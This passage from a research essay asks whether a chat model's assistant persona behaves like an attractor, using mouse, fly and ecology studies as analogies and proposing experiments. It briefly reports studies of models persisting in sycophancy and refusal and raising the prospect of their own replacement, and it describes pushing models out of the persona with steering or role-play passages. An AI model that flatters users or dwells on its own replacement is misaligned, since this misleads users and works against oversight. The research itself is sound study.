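| Copy of a choice held elsewhere | Returns to +1 | Returns to +1 |

Inagaki and colleagues briefly disturbed ALM with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Activity usually recovered and reached its original end point, but occasionally it went to the other end point and the mouse made the wrong movement. The recoveries count against the line of equally stable states, and the switches count against the simplest version of the copy. Mice also make mistakes without disturbance, so the switches are evidence only if they occur more often than ordinary errors.

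Later experiments made it less clear where the recovery comes from. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (2023) explains that if several areas each maintain the choice, the undisturbed ones can quickly restore it in the area that researchers silenced. The study briefly silenced one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that is connected to ALM in both directions. This produced a lasting bias in ALM's choice activity, so ALM doesn't maintain the choice alone.

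*Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) found a similar dependence in a different task, where activity in ALM ramps up before the mouse licks. After researchers silenced ALM, the timing signal recovered quickly. When they inhibited a group of cells in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, the signal in ALM paused and slipped back slightly, then resumed at nearly its usual rate without catching up. In the study's model, ALM follows a timer below the cortex. Someone who silenced only ALM would have seen the signal recover and could easily have concluded that the mechanism was in ALM. Recovery from activation steering raises the same problem, because the question in the prompt can bring a reply back to its subject after steering has pushed it away.

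Outside input doesn't always rule out an attractor, though. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) found that silencing the part of the thalamus that feeds ALM reduced activity in all of ALM's layers. But the thalamus could be supplying a general drive that both end points need, without favouring either. The input may also shape the basins. *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* (2023) trained artificial networks to imitate 807 ALM neurons, then disturbed the networks for half a second. The results were consistent with the paper's hypothesis that input from another part of the cortex affects how deep and how well separated the two basins are. If so, the basins are a property of ALM and its input together, and an experiment that changed the input would also change the basins it was meant to measure.

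### The fly's compass

Fruit flies have a ring of neurons near the centre of the brain. The ring has a single patch of activity, called a bump, whose position represents the direction the fly is facing. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) held flies by the head and let them fly in front of a display that turned as they steered. The bump followed the fly's heading and persisted in darkness.

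That alone didn't prove that the ring sustains the bump. A visual signal might have been fading slowly, or each neuron might have stayed active by itself. The researchers therefore used light to excite neurons elsewhere on the ring. As a new bump formed, the old one faded away. When they switched the light off, the new bump settled at a natural strength, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly.

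A lingering visual signal would have supported the old heading. Neurons that stayed active by themselves would not explain why the new bump extinguished the old one and drifted to neighbouring neurons. If the ring only displayed a heading computed elsewhere, the old heading should have reappeared once the light was off.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the new bump suppressed the old one directly or only blocked its visual input. They excited two places at once, keeping the light constant at one and increasing it at the other. Above a certain strength, the second bump always suppressed the first, as direct competition predicts. The bump also drifted gradually, as it would in a ring attractor. A simple winner-take-all network, in which the most active group silences all the others, could produce the same competition, but its bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant, random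 place.

The researchers then simulated a ring with broad connections, where a bump needs stronger input to jump farther, and one with short-range excitation, where the strength needed doesn't depend on distance. In the experiment, the laser power needed for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). That alone is weak evidence that the two are equal, but the input needed was also lower than the broad model predicted and matched the short-range model's prediction. By 2024, *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* could cite the fly circuit's connections as well as its activity as evidence of a ring attractor.

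The fly's bump did not return to its old position after the push. A ring attractor restores activity to a single bump of roughly normal width and strength, but it doesn't favour one heading over another. A lasting displacement can therefore be evidence for an attractor, and researchers have to say in advance which features should recover.

### Alternative stable states in ecology

Ecologists say a community has alternative stable states if it can persist in contrasting conditions in the same environment. A shallow lake, for instance, might be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explain that this matters for management because gradual change may have little effect until the lake crosses a threshold, after which the shift can be hard to reverse. They conclude that field observations can provide only hints of such states, and that experiments and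 models are needed too.

Ecologists have disagreed about what counts as evidence, partly because, as Beisner et al. (2003) point out, they use the term "alternative stable states" in two different contexts. Connell and Sousa (1983) set two strict requirements. The contrasting states must occur in the same environment, and each must maintain itself for at least one complete turnover, until every individual present at the start has died and been replaced. Otherwise, a community might seem stable only because its members live a long time. In one experiment, a mussel bed lasted 15 years after researchers removed the starfish that ate mussels, but its mussels were old and the bed was shrinking at the edges.

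Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, applied these requirements to 35 experiments. They sorted them into four kinds of test:

| Test | Method | States found | States absent | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Disturb the system and see whether it returns | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | Start from different conditions and see whether the difference lasts | 6 | 2 | 5 |
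| Random divergence | Treat several copies identically and see whether they settle in different states | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Discontinuity (hysteresis) | Change the environment one way, then back, and see whether the shifts occur at different points | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 8 | 14 |

These tests look for a second stable state, so a negative result doesn't rule out a single attractor with a very wide basin. If the assistant were the only attractor in a chat model, it would fail all of them.

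The only conclusive hysteresis test used baker's yeast. Researchers varied how fast fresh liquid flowed through a culture, which made the culture switch between steady and oscillating behaviour. When they returned the flow to the rate at which the culture had switched, it did not switch back. Such tests are slow because the system has to settle after every change in the environment.

Most of the inadequate studies were too short. In one comparison of grazing land, areas fenced off from cattle for 20 years were still covered in shrubs, which made shrubland look like a second stable state. But areas without cattle for 39 years had returned to grass. Schröder and colleagues put the plants' life span at about four decades, so the shorter period covered only half a turnover. However, they marked this life span as an estimate made after the fact, so the case illustrates the rule but doesn't test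 it independently.

A temporary state can also last for years in a lake. Removing large numbers of fish turned some murky Dutch lakes clear, but even the most stable of these eventually became murky again. An Arctic salt marsh provides stronger evidence for alternative states. Heavy grazing by geese had stripped it bare, and the plants had not returned 13 years after researchers fenced the geese out. Other experiments had found a feedback between plant loss and soil saltiness.

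Alternative states appeared in 10 of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments but in only 3 of the 9 conclusive field experiments. Natural variation may prevent such states from forming in the field or make them harder to detect. Schröder and colleagues doubt that differences in time scale explain the gap, because the numbers of conclusive studies, 12 and 9, are similar. But under their scoring rule, a recovery counts against alternative states whenever it happens, while a positive result requires a full turnover. A short study of long-lived species can therefore be negative or inadequate, but never positive. Ten of the 19 field experiments were inadequate, compared with 4 of the 16 laboratory experiments, so this rule could account for part of the gap.

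### Rules of evidence the fields share

Brief pushes are the most informative, because a default and an attractor can both stay displaced while a push lasts. In the fly experiment, the light was useful mainly because Kim and colleagues kept recording after they switched it off.

Outside input also has to stay constant. Neuroscientists use darkness or sleep for this, and ecologists require identical environments. Schröder and colleagues add that anything the system strongly affects is part of the system rather than its environment. By that definition, a user who responds to a model's replies is part of the system.

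How long researchers need to wait depends on the system's time scale. A single neuron usually holds a signal for 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a bump that lasts several seconds in darkness is informative. In the pull-back model with f = 0.6, only 8 percent of a displacement remains after five turns. With f = 0.9, 35 percent remains after ten turns, and an experimenter who stopped there could mistake a slow return for a failure to return. Researchers can therefore draw a conclusion early only if the system has already returned.

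Starting runs from both sides helps distinguish a slow return from a second attractor. With one attractor and f = 0.9, runs that start at 0 and −4 are only about 1.4 apart after ten turns, although the lower run is still well short of 0. In the two-basin model, with its boundary at −5, runs that start at −4 and −6 diverge until they are nearly 10 apart. The runs need the same input throughout, or the difference between them may reflect what each user said.

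Researchers also have to work out what they would see if there were no attractor. Sudden changes in the fish populations and climate of the North Pacific looked like shifts between stable states until longer records suggested a regular cycle lasting decades. Similarly, the ecological tests for density dependence failed because random series could pass them. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing conditions in which the rival models predicted different movements of the bump.

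### Where the comparison breaks down

Perturbing a language model leaves a record in its context. After a user stops arguing, the arguments remain in the transcript, and the model processes them again with every reply. Brief activation steering leaves similar traces. In contrast, when neuroscientists switch off a light they are using to perturb a brain, the direct perturbation ends and only its effects on the brain remain.

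This also complicates the turnover rule. Ecologists wait until every individual has been replaced to see whether a state can outlast its original members. In a chat that keeps its whole transcript, no text is replaced. If old text does drop out, the model could return to the assistant persona only because the text that pushed it away is gone (washout). Researchers need to remove the text that created a new persona when testing whether that persona can sustain itself, but keep it when testing whether the assistant returns despite the push.

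A chat model has no equivalent of darkness either. A fly's brain stays active when the display goes dark, but a chat model computes nothing until it receives input. Researchers therefore have to choose a neutral message, and the template around it still biases the model towards acting as the assistant.

In other ways, a language model is much easier to study. Researchers can save its exact context, run one copy with a push and another without it, and repeat both hundreds of times. Neuroscientists have to compare different trials, in which an animal may be more tired or less attentive, and ecologists have to compare plots that were never identical. The model's two copies start from the same context, so any difference between them beyond sampling noise comes from the push.

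## Experiments that would tell the two apart

The table compares the main language-model cases with the four conditions for an attractor. "Not met" means someone ran a relevant test and found no clear sign of the condition.

| Case | Depends on the model's own output | Varied starts converge | Returns while the push remains | Has a point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Zou's neutral openings | Met, in repetitive texts | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
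| Beckmann and Butlin's edited chat | Met | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues' long chats | Not tested | Not tested | Met once, after requests for help | Not tested |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters | Not tested | Met in part | Met in part | Not tested |
| Dongre and colleagues' bounded drift | Not met | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| McKenzie and colleagues' steered answers | Met | Not tested | Met in 3.8 percent of replies | Not tested |
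| Akarlar's patched answers | Not met | Not tested | Not tested | Not met |
| Claude talking to itself | Met | Met in part | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ko and Geiping's debates | Met | Met for three of eight models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues' paraphrases | Met | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perez and colleagues' retellings | Met | Met, with the original text gone | Not tested | Not tested |
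| Kaplanski's injected text | Not tested | Not tested | Not met | Not tested |
| Jones's embedding loop | Met | Met close to each cycle | Not tested | Met, numerically |

Most of the cases agree on the first condition, which rules out the simplest default for those behaviours, but they differ on the other three. Convergence appears mainly in loops without a user. Behaviour returns under a continuing push only where something else could explain the return, such as a helpful request or an instruction that was losing influence. Only Jones found a boundary, and his loop has no persona. No study of the assistant persona has tested all four conditions.

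Six experiments could supply the missing evidence. In each, researchers write the user's messages in advance, save a conversation, run many copies of it, and score each reply for how assistant-like it is.

| Experiment | Default | Evidence accumulation | Attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| History swap | Same reply after both histories | Replies differ, and the difference lasts | Replies differ, and the difference shrinks |
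| Push and release | Full return at once if the text is deleted, none while it keeps its influence | Partial return on deletion, then level | Gradual return in both arms |
| Cutting the loop | No effect | Displacement shrinks | Displacement shrinks |
| Graded displacement | Full return at every strength once the text is gone | Average stays where the push left it | Gradual return, up to a boundary if there is a second basin |
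| Ramp up and down | Same path both ways | A gap that widens if the ramp is slower | One basin: a gap that shrinks if the ramp is slower. Two basins: a gap that remains |
| Long runs from varied starts | Replies match fresh ones, apart from a fixed effect of the opening | Runs split, and each group's average stays put | Groups converge while the openings remain |

### Swapping the history

To build a displaced history, researchers tell the model to play another character, collect its replies to a fixed set of user messages, and then delete the instruction. The assistant-like history has the same user messages with the model's ordinary replies. Both histories end with the same new message, which the model answers a few hundred times. Researchers compare these first answers between the two groups to see whether past replies matter. They then continue the conversations with neutral messages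 to see whether the gap between the groups closes.

The main confound is copying. A model can reuse the layout and phrases of its earlier replies without keeping the character, so the score has to ignore shared wording. The histories also need to be the same length, because *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models acting as agents imitated their own earlier responses more strongly when the context was longer, even in identical situations.

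Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They asked three open models series of questions and recorded whether each reply contained a false answer, a refusal, or sycophancy (agreement with the user's stated view). For each behaviour, they added the probability that it recurs in the next reply after appearing in one to the probability that it stays absent after being absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply doesn't help predict the next one and 2 if the behaviour never starts or stops, so the excess over 1 corresponds to f in the pull-back model. The excess was 0.57 and 0.59 on two sets of requests that test refusal, but only about 0.12 for false answers.

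However, Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one harmful request by default will usually refuse a similar one, regardless of its earlier answers. When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared.

A further test on Llama-3.1-8B held the current question fixed and compared cases in which the previous reply did or did not show the behaviour. The published percentages give an excess of 0.03 to 0.20 across the six datasets, and of 0.17 and 0.05 on the two refusal sets. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough, because this test used one model and only questions that it had answered both with and without the behaviour. Even the smaller excess may not come entirely from the model's replies. The model always chose its most likely token, so its previous reply could differ only if the earlier context did.

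Simhi and colleagues also describe a "geometric trap". Across models and datasets, persistence correlated at 0.78 with the angle between the average activations for replies with and without the behaviour. But when they shuffled the questions, persistence fell while the angles stayed much the same. This suggests that a large angle, which shows that a model represents the two states differently, isn't enough to keep the model in either state.

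Persistence is also evidence for an attractor only if some states persist more than others. If the assistant persona is the only attractor, conversation histories that depart from it should influence the model less over time, while assistant-like histories should keep their influence. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found no such difference in problem-solving conversations. Models' final answers stuck closely to their previous responses, about equally for good and bad histories. This is inertia without a preferred state, although the study measured reasoning rather than persona.

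### Pushing and letting go

In the second experiment, a passage draws the model into another character for one reply, and neutral messages follow for ten or more turns. One group of runs keeps the passage in the context, a second removes it after that first reply, and a third never includes it.

The main confound in the first group of experiments is that the passage may lose influence while it is still in the context. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured this kind of fading by giving small open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then tracking how much the models' activations still differed. Beyond the first few layers, the difference fell roughly as t^−0.6, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so it shrank to about a quarter of its size between token 100 and token 1,000. It faded at the same rate whether the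 prompts were two unrelated sentences or two sentences that differed in a single word.

The likely reason is attention decay, which may also make assigned personas fade. When Xiang raised the prompt's share of attention, the fading slowed. A mild version of this boost made a 160-million-parameter model only 2.6 percent worse on a standard measure of text prediction. In a small chat model told to answer only in French, a similar boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. Researchers could apply the same boost to the passage that pushes the model away from the assistant. If the model still returned to the assistant, fading would be a much less likely explanation. Xiang measured the rate of fading only in pretrained models, so the rate may differ after instruction tuning.

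Finding neutral messages is a second problem, since ordinary requests cue the assistant persona. Researchers can test each candidate message by calculating the probability the model assigns to it after an assistant-like history and after one in which the persona has been displaced, keeping the message only if the two probabilities are about equal. They could also have the model write one long reply with no new turns, to check whether the chat template's markers restore the persona.

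If researchers use activation steering instead of a passage, they should switch the steering off in every run, then recompute the model's stored intermediate results from the text in half of the runs. A displacement that survives only in the runs with the old stored results depends on an altered internal state, but if it survives in both halves, it can persist through the text alone.

### Cutting the loop

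In the third experiment, researchers displace the model, then replace its earlier replies with neutral text of equal length while keeping every user message. If the next reply is as displaced as before, the model's past output wasn't sustaining the displacement. A change would be evidence against a default, but it would be consistent with both evidence accumulation and an attractor, so this experiment can't distinguish between those two.

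*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to task performance. Five models received the details of a task over several turns. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the average final score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match each reply's original length raised it by 0.068, so a shorter context doesn't explain the effect.

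The average combines effects in opposite directions. Removing the model's replies raised scores by 0.223 in tasks that required calling software functions but lowered them by 0.133 in coding. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its own replies, while the other four models scored higher on average. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) also found mixed effects. Good assistant replies helped models keep to a constraint by restating it, but in tasks where the user kept changing the details, a model's own summaries could preserve outdated values.

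Li and colleagues also edited one reply at a time in conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Among conversations with a pass-or-fail score, 48.4 percent had at least one edit that turned failure into success. Chance could account for much of this figure. There were about six edits per conversation, and if each rerun had a 10 percent chance of succeeding regardless of the edit, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 percent of conversations. Results did vary between reruns, even at temperature 0. Of 60 edits that the researchers selected for their large effects and ran three times, 43 had the same kind of effect each time. Replaying each conversation without edits would measure how often it succeeds by chance.

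An edit's effect was almost unrelated to its distance from the final message, but under the pull-back model, the effect of an early edit should have mostly faded by then. So an early mistake seems able to affect task performance as much as a late one.

For personas, the main confound is the replacement text. "Acknowledged" sounds like an assistant, so a displaced model could return to the assistant persona because the filler cued it. Researchers would need fillers in several registers, including some that sound no more like the assistant than like the other character. The final message must also be one whose reply could depend on the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4 percent of user requests in the middle of real conversations could be answered from the current message alone. Such requests would easily produce a null result.

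### Finding the point of no return

The fourth experiment varies the strength of the push. Researchers might show the model one, two, four or eight sample replies in another character, remove the samples after its first displaced reply, and follow each run for the same number of neutral turns.

A sudden change at some strength isn't enough to show a boundary, because the evidence-accumulation formula of Bigelow and colleagues also gives a steep curve without any basin.

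It is useful to compare the curve just after the push with the curve ten turns later. Suppose one strength leaves 60 percent of runs in the assistant persona and a stronger one leaves 40 percent. Under ideal evidence accumulation, single runs become more settled but the averages stay at 60 and 40. With two basins and a boundary between those strengths, the averages might move apart, to 80 and 20. With a single attractor, both averages should rise. The samples have to be removed from the context before this comparison, or they could continue to influence the model and flatten the later curve.

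The main confound is that a strong push can make the text incoherent. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered models through single neurons and found that the output sometimes collapsed into repetition before the intended behaviour appeared. Researchers should therefore score coherence separately and not count an incoherent reply as a second persona.

### Ramping up and back down

In the fifth experiment, the push increases a little at every turn until the model leaves the assistant persona, then decreases at the same rate. If there is hysteresis, the model would behave differently at the same strength of push depending on whether the push was increasing or decreasing.

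Slow response is the main confound, because even one basin produces a gap. Take the pull-back model with f = 0.6 and change the push by 0.25 per turn. Each reply then lags behind its settled value by

f × 0.25 / (1 − f)² = 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.16 ≈ 0.94

The lag has opposite signs on the way up and the way down, so the paths are about 1.9 apart. Halving the speed halves the gap. But in the two-basin model from the first section, a gap remains however slowly the push changes.

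Evidence accumulation produces a gap for a different reason: the context is already full of displaced replies when the return begins. A slower ramp adds more of these replies, so it should widen the gap. Running the ramp at three speeds could therefore separate the explanations.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows that a gap alone is weak evidence, because simple persistence can produce one. The study deliberately built hysteresis into an agent by adding an emotional-state variable, then measured the area between its decline and its recovery. The area was zero without the variable, 4.36 when the variable simply persisted from step to step, and 21.19 when it had strong momentum.

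### Long runs and fresh replies

For the last experiment, researchers start long conversations in many characters, registers and languages. They send the same neutral messages in every conversation and keep the full transcript. They also send each message in a fresh chat. If there is an attractor, the conversations should converge despite their different starts, and the replies in the fresh chats show how much of the common end state is the default.

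The shared messages are the main confound. If message 20 asks for a checklist, every run will produce one, and without fresh replies for comparison, the experimenter would mistake this for convergence.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compared therapy-style interviews with chat models against a baseline in which each question began a fresh chat. It scored how often the models returned to themes such as their training, safety tests and the prospect of replacement. The total score in fresh chats was 96.4 percent of the score with the full history, so a default could explain nearly all of the overall level. But the conversation history also affected the trend, which the totals don't show. The themes became more frequent during the interview when the model kept its transcript, and less frequent across the same questions in fresh chats.

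Without the baseline, a common ending is hard to interpret. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other, starting from various opening sentences, and many conversations became repetitive. The models shared no memory and could write only 50 tokens at a time, so the openings may have lost their influence early.

Xiang reports a small result that looks more like convergence. When a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote freely after a prompt, it usually continued in the prompt's language. But between 4 and 11 of every 32 runs switched language, mostly to Chinese, which Xiang calls the model's dominant mode. Since most switches went in one direction, the average may have drifted toward the default while the prompt was still in the context. The test used only three scenes, and a larger test would need equal numbers of runs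 starting in each language.

### Base and tuned checkpoints

Instruction tuning could create a restoring force or only raise the prior for the assistant. To find out which, researchers would repeat each experiment on checkpoints of one model, such as OLMo, from the base version through instruction tuning to the end of reinforcement learning.

Every checkpoint should receive the same plain-text labels for the user and assistant instead of a chat template. Researchers should choose the pushes in advance, rather than select runs by their scores, to avoid regression to the mean.

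The useful measure is the share of the displacement, relative to unpushed runs of the same checkpoint, that disappears per turn. A tuned model may start at 94 percent assistant replies and a base model at 70 percent, which is a difference in defaults. If both lose the same share of a displacement per turn, tuning has changed the default without strengthening the pull back to it. If only the tuned model's displacement shrinks, tuning probably created the pull.

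### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers run the push-and-release experiment on 40 conversations, with ten copies of each in every arm, so each arm has 400 runs. The push comes just before the reply at turn 6, and ten neutral messages follow. A judge decides whether each reply sounds like the assistant.

| Arm | Assistant replies at turn 6 | Turn 7 | Turn 16 |
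|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Passage kept | 30% | 33% | 58% |
| Passage deleted after turn 6 | 30% | 52% | 77% |

The stochastic floor here, the rate at which two unpushed copies would differ by chance, is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 11 percent. A run from the second arm would differ from its unpushed copy about 43 percent of the time at turn 16, so about a quarter of the apparent switches would occur without any push. The table therefore compares shares across arms instead of counting switches.

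The rise from 30 to 58 percent in the second arm could come from an attractor or from the passage losing influence. The third arm distinguishes between these explanations because the passage is no longer there.

A default would be back at 94 percent by turn 7. For evidence accumulation, the expected figure depends on how much the model's own reply counts. An assistant share of 94 percent corresponds to log-odds of 2.75, and the push to 30 percent is a change of −3.6. Suppose that one reply carries as much evidence as the passage did. Once the passage has gone, the 30 percent of runs that replied as the assistant become almost certain to continue that way, and the other 70 percent have log-odds of −0.85, or a 30 percent chance of returning. The average is

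0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.30 ≈ 0.51

An ideal predictor would stay at that average. The invented result matches the average at turn 7 but rises to 77 percent by turn 16, which favours an attractor. Over those nine turns, the gap to the unpushed runs shrinks from 42 points to 17, so f is about 0.90.

With 400 independent runs per arm, the standard error of the 25-point rise would be about 3.3 points. But copies of one conversation resemble each other, and if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows to about 4.5 points. The 25-point rise would still be more than five times the standard error, but the experiment would probably miss a true rise of less than about 13 points.

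One remaining explanation would be that the model forgets its displaced reply and falls back on its prior, as successive learners do in a retelling chain. Even with this cause, the return would meet the definition of an attractor, because it would still be gradual and pass through the model's own output. Boosting attention to the displaced reply would test this explanation, because the return should slow down if forgetting is the cause.

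### What would refute the attractor claim

Two results in the third arm would count decisively against an attractor for this kind of push. If the runs were back at 94 percent by turn 7, the model's displaced reply would have had no effect, and a default would be enough to explain the result. If they jumped to about 51 percent and stayed there, past replies would matter but nothing would be pulling the average back. The second result would count only if it held at several push strengths, since one strong push might have carried the runs into another basin.

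The claim also needs a time scale, stated in advance. If f = 0.99, about 90 percent of a displacement would remain after ten turns, and this experiment would probably not detect the return. An average that stays flat over ten turns therefore refutes only the claim that an assistant recovers within ten turns.

### Kelly's case for a trajectory level

Philosophers of science disagree about whether it is useful to talk about attractors at all. Matthew Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, argues that it is. He thinks the usual account, in which a model only samples from context-dependent probabilities, cannot address questions such as whether a mode of behaviour is harder to leave than to enter. He therefore proposes a separate "trajectory level" of explanation, which describes generation as movement through more and less stable regions.

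Kelly bases part of his case on the architecture of language models. Their attention calculation is mathematically equivalent to an update in a modern Hopfield network, a type of memory that moves from a partial pattern toward a stored one. Kelly acknowledges that this applies only within a single pass through the model, so it doesn't show that a conversation has attractors. He also cites work by McKenzie and Dongre and their colleagues, but accepts that none of the existing evidence distinguishes his account from its rivals.

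His proposed test is an asymmetry coefficient:

A = resistance to leaving a mode / resistance to entering it

Resistance is the smallest steering strength that moves the model across a fixed threshold. Kelly expects A to be about 1 if ordinary conditioning on context explains everything. If training has reinforced only certain modes, such as refusal or apology, A should exceed 1 for those modes alone. If the model's own text just reinforces itself, A should exceed 1 but the model should leave the mode gradually. If the modes are attractors, A should exceed 1 even for neutral modes such as formality, the model should leave abruptly, and resistance should depend on how the model entered the mode. Kelly has no data yet, but he names results that would count against his view, including smooth exits from every mode.

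The first prediction is wrong for at least one conditioning model. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, so the coefficient needed to enter or leave a persona depends on how far the starting point is from even odds. Suppose the log-odds of the assistant persona are 3 in an ordinary chat and one unit of steering changes them by 1. Leaving the persona then takes 3 units. If a user's passage has lowered the log-odds to −1, re-entering the persona takes 1 unit, so A is 3/1 = 3 without any basin. If the passage has lowered them to −4, re-entering takes 4 units and A is 3/4 = 0.75.

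An abrupt exit has the same weakness as evidence. Suppose the assistant persona's log-odds start at 6 and each unit of steering lowers them by 1. Steering by 2 units then lowers the persona's probability only from 99.8 to 98.2 percent, while steering by 6 lowers it to 50 percent and by 8 to 12 percent. The persona appears stable at first and then drops away quickly, even though each unit of steering has the same effect on the log-odds.

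Kelly considers dependence on the route the strongest evidence, if the contexts match. But if two contexts contain exactly the same text, an unsteered model gives the same probabilities for what comes next, however that text was produced. The exception is a model whose stored results still carry the effects of earlier steering, and recomputing those results from the text would test for this. If the contexts match only in a score, the remaining differences in the text could explain any difference in resistance.

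The default, evidence accumulation and pull-back models are all rules for getting from a context to the next reply, so all three fit the opposing view that sampling from context-dependent probabilities fully explains the behaviour. That view therefore fits any outcome of the six experiments and can't be used to predict which one will occur. It also leaves room for questions about stability, because the theory of Markov chains defines metastable regions and escape times from such probabilities.

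These experiments can't distinguish the trajectory level from context-conditioned sampling when both are stated in general terms, because they then predict the same results. A specific default and a specific attractor do predict different results, most clearly for the average after the push ends. The word "attractor" is worth keeping if using it commits someone to such a prediction. If a model's replies late in a conversation match its replies in a fresh one, "default" already describes the behaviour.
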